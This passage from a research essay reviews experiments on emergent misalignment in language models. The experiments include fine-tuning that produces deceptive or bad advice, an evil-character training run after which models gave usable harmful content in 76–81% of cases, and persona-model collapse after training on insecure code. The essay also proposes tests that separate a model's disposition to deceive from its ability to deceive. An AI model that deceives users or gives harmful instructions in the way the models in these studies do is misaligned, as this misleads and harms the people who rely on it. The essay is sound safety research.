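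It is less clear whether the model lost the ability to deceive. A margin of 9.31 nats corresponds to odds of about 11,000 to 1 in favor of the villain's reply, and 3.50 nats to about 33 to 1, so on average the constrained model still finds the villain's reply much more probable than a refusal. Because the alternative is a refusal, the margin would also fall if the model wrote villains as well as before but had become more likely to refuse. A better test of ability would compare the probabilities the model gives to a convincing lie and an unconvincing one.

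Nadaf also points out that both margins rise when text by a bad author becomes more likely, so an intervention that suppresses all such text lowers both. Calling one fall a benefit and the other a drawback then only labels the two sets of prompts differently. A weaker constraint might have separated the two margins. Nadaf planned but did not run one that removed four fifths of the component.

In a control for the separability edit, Nadaf deleted the leading direction for depicting bad characters from a model with no bad training. The margin for depicting them fell by 0.799, while the margin for misaligned answers fell by only 0.048. Depiction can therefore weaken while the tendency toward misaligned answers stays nearly the same. This is half of the evidence needed to show that the two are separable. A developer needs the other half, an edit that reduces misalignment while preserving depiction,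 but the edit designed to do this lowered depiction more than misalignment.

### Bad advice that survives blocking

The penalty that Ustaomeroglu and Qu put on 20 SAE latents had the opposite effect from Nadaf's projection. The blocked models behaved much better elsewhere but still gave the bad advice they had been trained on, at a rate only about 4% lower in relative terms. With a different selection of latents, misalignment fell by 98% and the rate of bad advice rose by 40% in relative terms. The rate is an average over six subjects, so one or two where it had been low could account for such a large relative rise.

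As with insecure code, the bad financial advice that remains after blocking is deceptive if the model could still give correct advice, and incompetent if it could not. If the advice is deceptive, blocking would have separated a broad disposition toward harm from a narrow one toward misleading people about money. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured adherence, training loss, incoherence and refusals, none of which distinguishes deception from incompetence here.

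The 4% loss suggests that the penalty works precisely, but it is weak evidence about K. The penalty might have left the model's skill at writing and recognizing liars intact, or damaged it as much as the write-core constraint seems to have done.

### Skills that survive character training

Su and colleagues studied the opposite change, from a good character to a bad one. MMLU scores stayed nearly steady, so they concluded that the change preserves general capabilities.

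In a second experiment, they tested more dangerous skills by giving the models 100 malicious instructions, framed to appeal to the trained character. They counted a reply only if a judge model found usable harmful content in it, such as working code or step-by-step instructions. The original Llama and Qwen models produced such content 1% and 0% of the time. After evil-character training, the rates were 76% and 81%. The training answers were about subjects like health and cars, so they probably did not teach the models to carry out these instructions. More likely, the models already had the skills and the original character refused to use them, as the selector hypothesis predicts.

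This evidence is limited because a judge model can mistake plausible code for working code, and because writing harmful instructions is a different skill from misleading someone. Su and colleagues also describe their evidence from persona vectors as correlational, so their experiments do not establish that a change in the character representation unlocked the skills.

### Persona-model collapse

The main challenge to the idea that K stays fixed comes from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026). Costa and Vicente use "persona model" to mean the machinery a language model uses to represent characters and keep them distinct. The persona selection model implies that bad training moves the Assistant toward a darker character and leaves the rest of the repertoire intact. Costa and Vicente propose that such training also damages the repertoire.

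The experiment used three versions each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned on secure code. Every version played 100 characters, such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora", and rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5 in character. Each character rated each statement ten times, giving 30,000 ratings per version.

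| Measure | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings at 0 or 5 (19% in the original) | 73% | 48% |
| Distance of the ratings from the original models' (KL divergence) | 2.03 bits | 0.57 bits |
| Average fall in consistency, four models | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o's character–statement pairs with repeated ratings at least 4 points apart | 109 of 3,000 | 2 of 3,000 |

KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and it averaged 0.19 bits between the original models. Consistency is one divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated ratings, so a 75% fall means the ratings were spread about four times as widely, and a 60% fall means about two and a half times as widely.

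The harm in the training data accounts for only part of the lost consistency, since most of it also appeared after training on secure code. The two Qwen models became much less coherent in ordinary conversation after either kind of training, so their role-play may have suffered from general damage. The evidence is clearest for GPT-4o, which stayed coherent after training on insecure code and lost 25.7 percentage points more consistency than the secure version, the largest gap of the four models. GPT-4o's ratings on a personality questionnaire showed the same pattern, with 60.4% at the ends of the scale after insecure code, 27.1% after secure code and 29.8% in the original model.

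Costa and Vicente also tested whether the models had simply become less capable. None of the four showed a detectable loss on 228 MMLU questions after training on insecure code. All three versions of GPT-4o also looked up the right number in a small table 300 times out of 300, using the same answer format as the questionnaire. A model's MMLU score can therefore stay steady while the way it plays characters changes greatly, which weakens Su and colleagues' inference from MMLU to capabilities in general.

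After training on insecure code, the spread between the characters' average ratings grew by 70% on average, so "collapse" does not mean that the characters became alike. Two characters who had rated a statement 2 and 4 might now rate it 0 and 5. The models lost gradation and consistency, and a liar needs both, because a false account has to be plausible and stay the same when the victim asks again. If the loss extends from questionnaires to conversation, misaligned training could make a model more willing to deceive but worse at it. Costa and Vicente did not test deception or fiction.

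They looked for the collapse inside Qwen3-235B as well, by recording its activations on descriptions of 1,000 characters. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the differences between characters occupy:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.7. If training only moved every character the same distance toward villainy, the ratio would not change. At the last layer it was 10.5% lower than in the original after insecure code and about 3.5% lower after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the gap between the two was only about half a percentage point, and there was one training run for each kind of code.

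When the original models played eight openly cruel characters, such as a vengeful prison guard, they gave low ratings to statements about care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything, including those statements. Costa and Vicente also argue from this that the Assistant had not simply become one of these cruel characters. But a deceptive character would also claim to care about fairness, and a model that had merely started agreeing with every statement would give the same ratings, so the questionnaire can't be used to distinguish these possibilities.

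Harmful advice had weaker effects. When Costa and Vicente fine-tuned two Qwen models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, consistency fell by 38% to 47%, compared with 26% after good medical advice. The spread between characters grew by only 4% to 16%. They used a lower learning rate for these runs, so the size of the drop may depend on the intensity of the training as well as its content.

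### The missing experiment

Removing a tendency doesn't always leave knowledge intact, even outside the study of misalignment. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) ablated the direction for politically sensitive topics in four censored or partly censored models. Three then answered factually, but the fourth answered with wrong historical events and had a confabulation rate of 72%.

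No experiment described here has separated the disposition to deceive from the ability to do so. Ustaomeroglu and Qu separated a broad disposition from a narrow one, and Su and colleagues changed a model's character without lowering its academic scores. Nadaf measured something close to the ability to portray a bad character, but only for an intervention that barely reduced misalignment, not for the projection that eliminated it. Nadaf identifies the 120 in-character prompts as the test that could show what the projection removed, and running them on the projected model would be an easy first step.

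In a full experiment, researchers would compare the original model, a version fine-tuned on deceptive data until it deceives often, and versions fine-tuned on the same data with the persona blocked at several strengths. As a control, they would block a random subspace that carries as much of the activation as the persona does. They would give every version four tests:

- **Unprompted deception.** The model answers questions whose answers it has shown elsewhere that it knows. In half of them it has something to gain from a false answer, because a model that lies only for a purpose may look honest on the rest.
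- **Portrayal.** The model writes a con man talking to a victim. Readers who don't know which version wrote the scene judge whether the victim would be fooled, and refusals count separately.
- **Recognition.** The model finds the lies in other people's conversations, including lies by omission.
- **Prediction of beliefs.** The model predicts what a character will think after missing a piece of news, in stories where nobody is lying.

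None of these depends on an alignment score, so the benefit and the cost could not move together by construction. The results at different blocking strengths would distinguish several possibilities:

| Unprompted deception | Portrayal and recognition | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to the original's level | Stay at the original's level | Blocking removed the tendency and kept the ability |
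| Falls | Fall in proportion at every strength | Blocking suppressed everything connected with deceptive characters |
| Falls | Recognition holds, but the model refuses to portray liars | Blocking made the model less willing, and the ability may remain |
| Holds | Fall | The blocked features serve depiction, not the tendency |

In the third case, adding a few examples of villain dialogue to the prompt could show whether the ability remains. If the model immediately writes good villains again, it had not lost the ability.

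Costa and Vicente propose a useful companion experiment: fine-tune the healthy model on harmful data while a second training objective keeps its role-played questionnaire answers close to the original's. If the Assistant still became malicious while the characters the model plays stayed nuanced and steady on new questions, that would show that a model's character can change without damage to its persona model.

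A repaired model that no longer deceives but portrays and recognizes liars as well as before might be easier to corrupt than the original model. Retraining both on a small amount of deceptive data would show whether it is. If the two were about equally easy to corrupt, the remaining ability to portray liars would add no risk beyond that of the original model.
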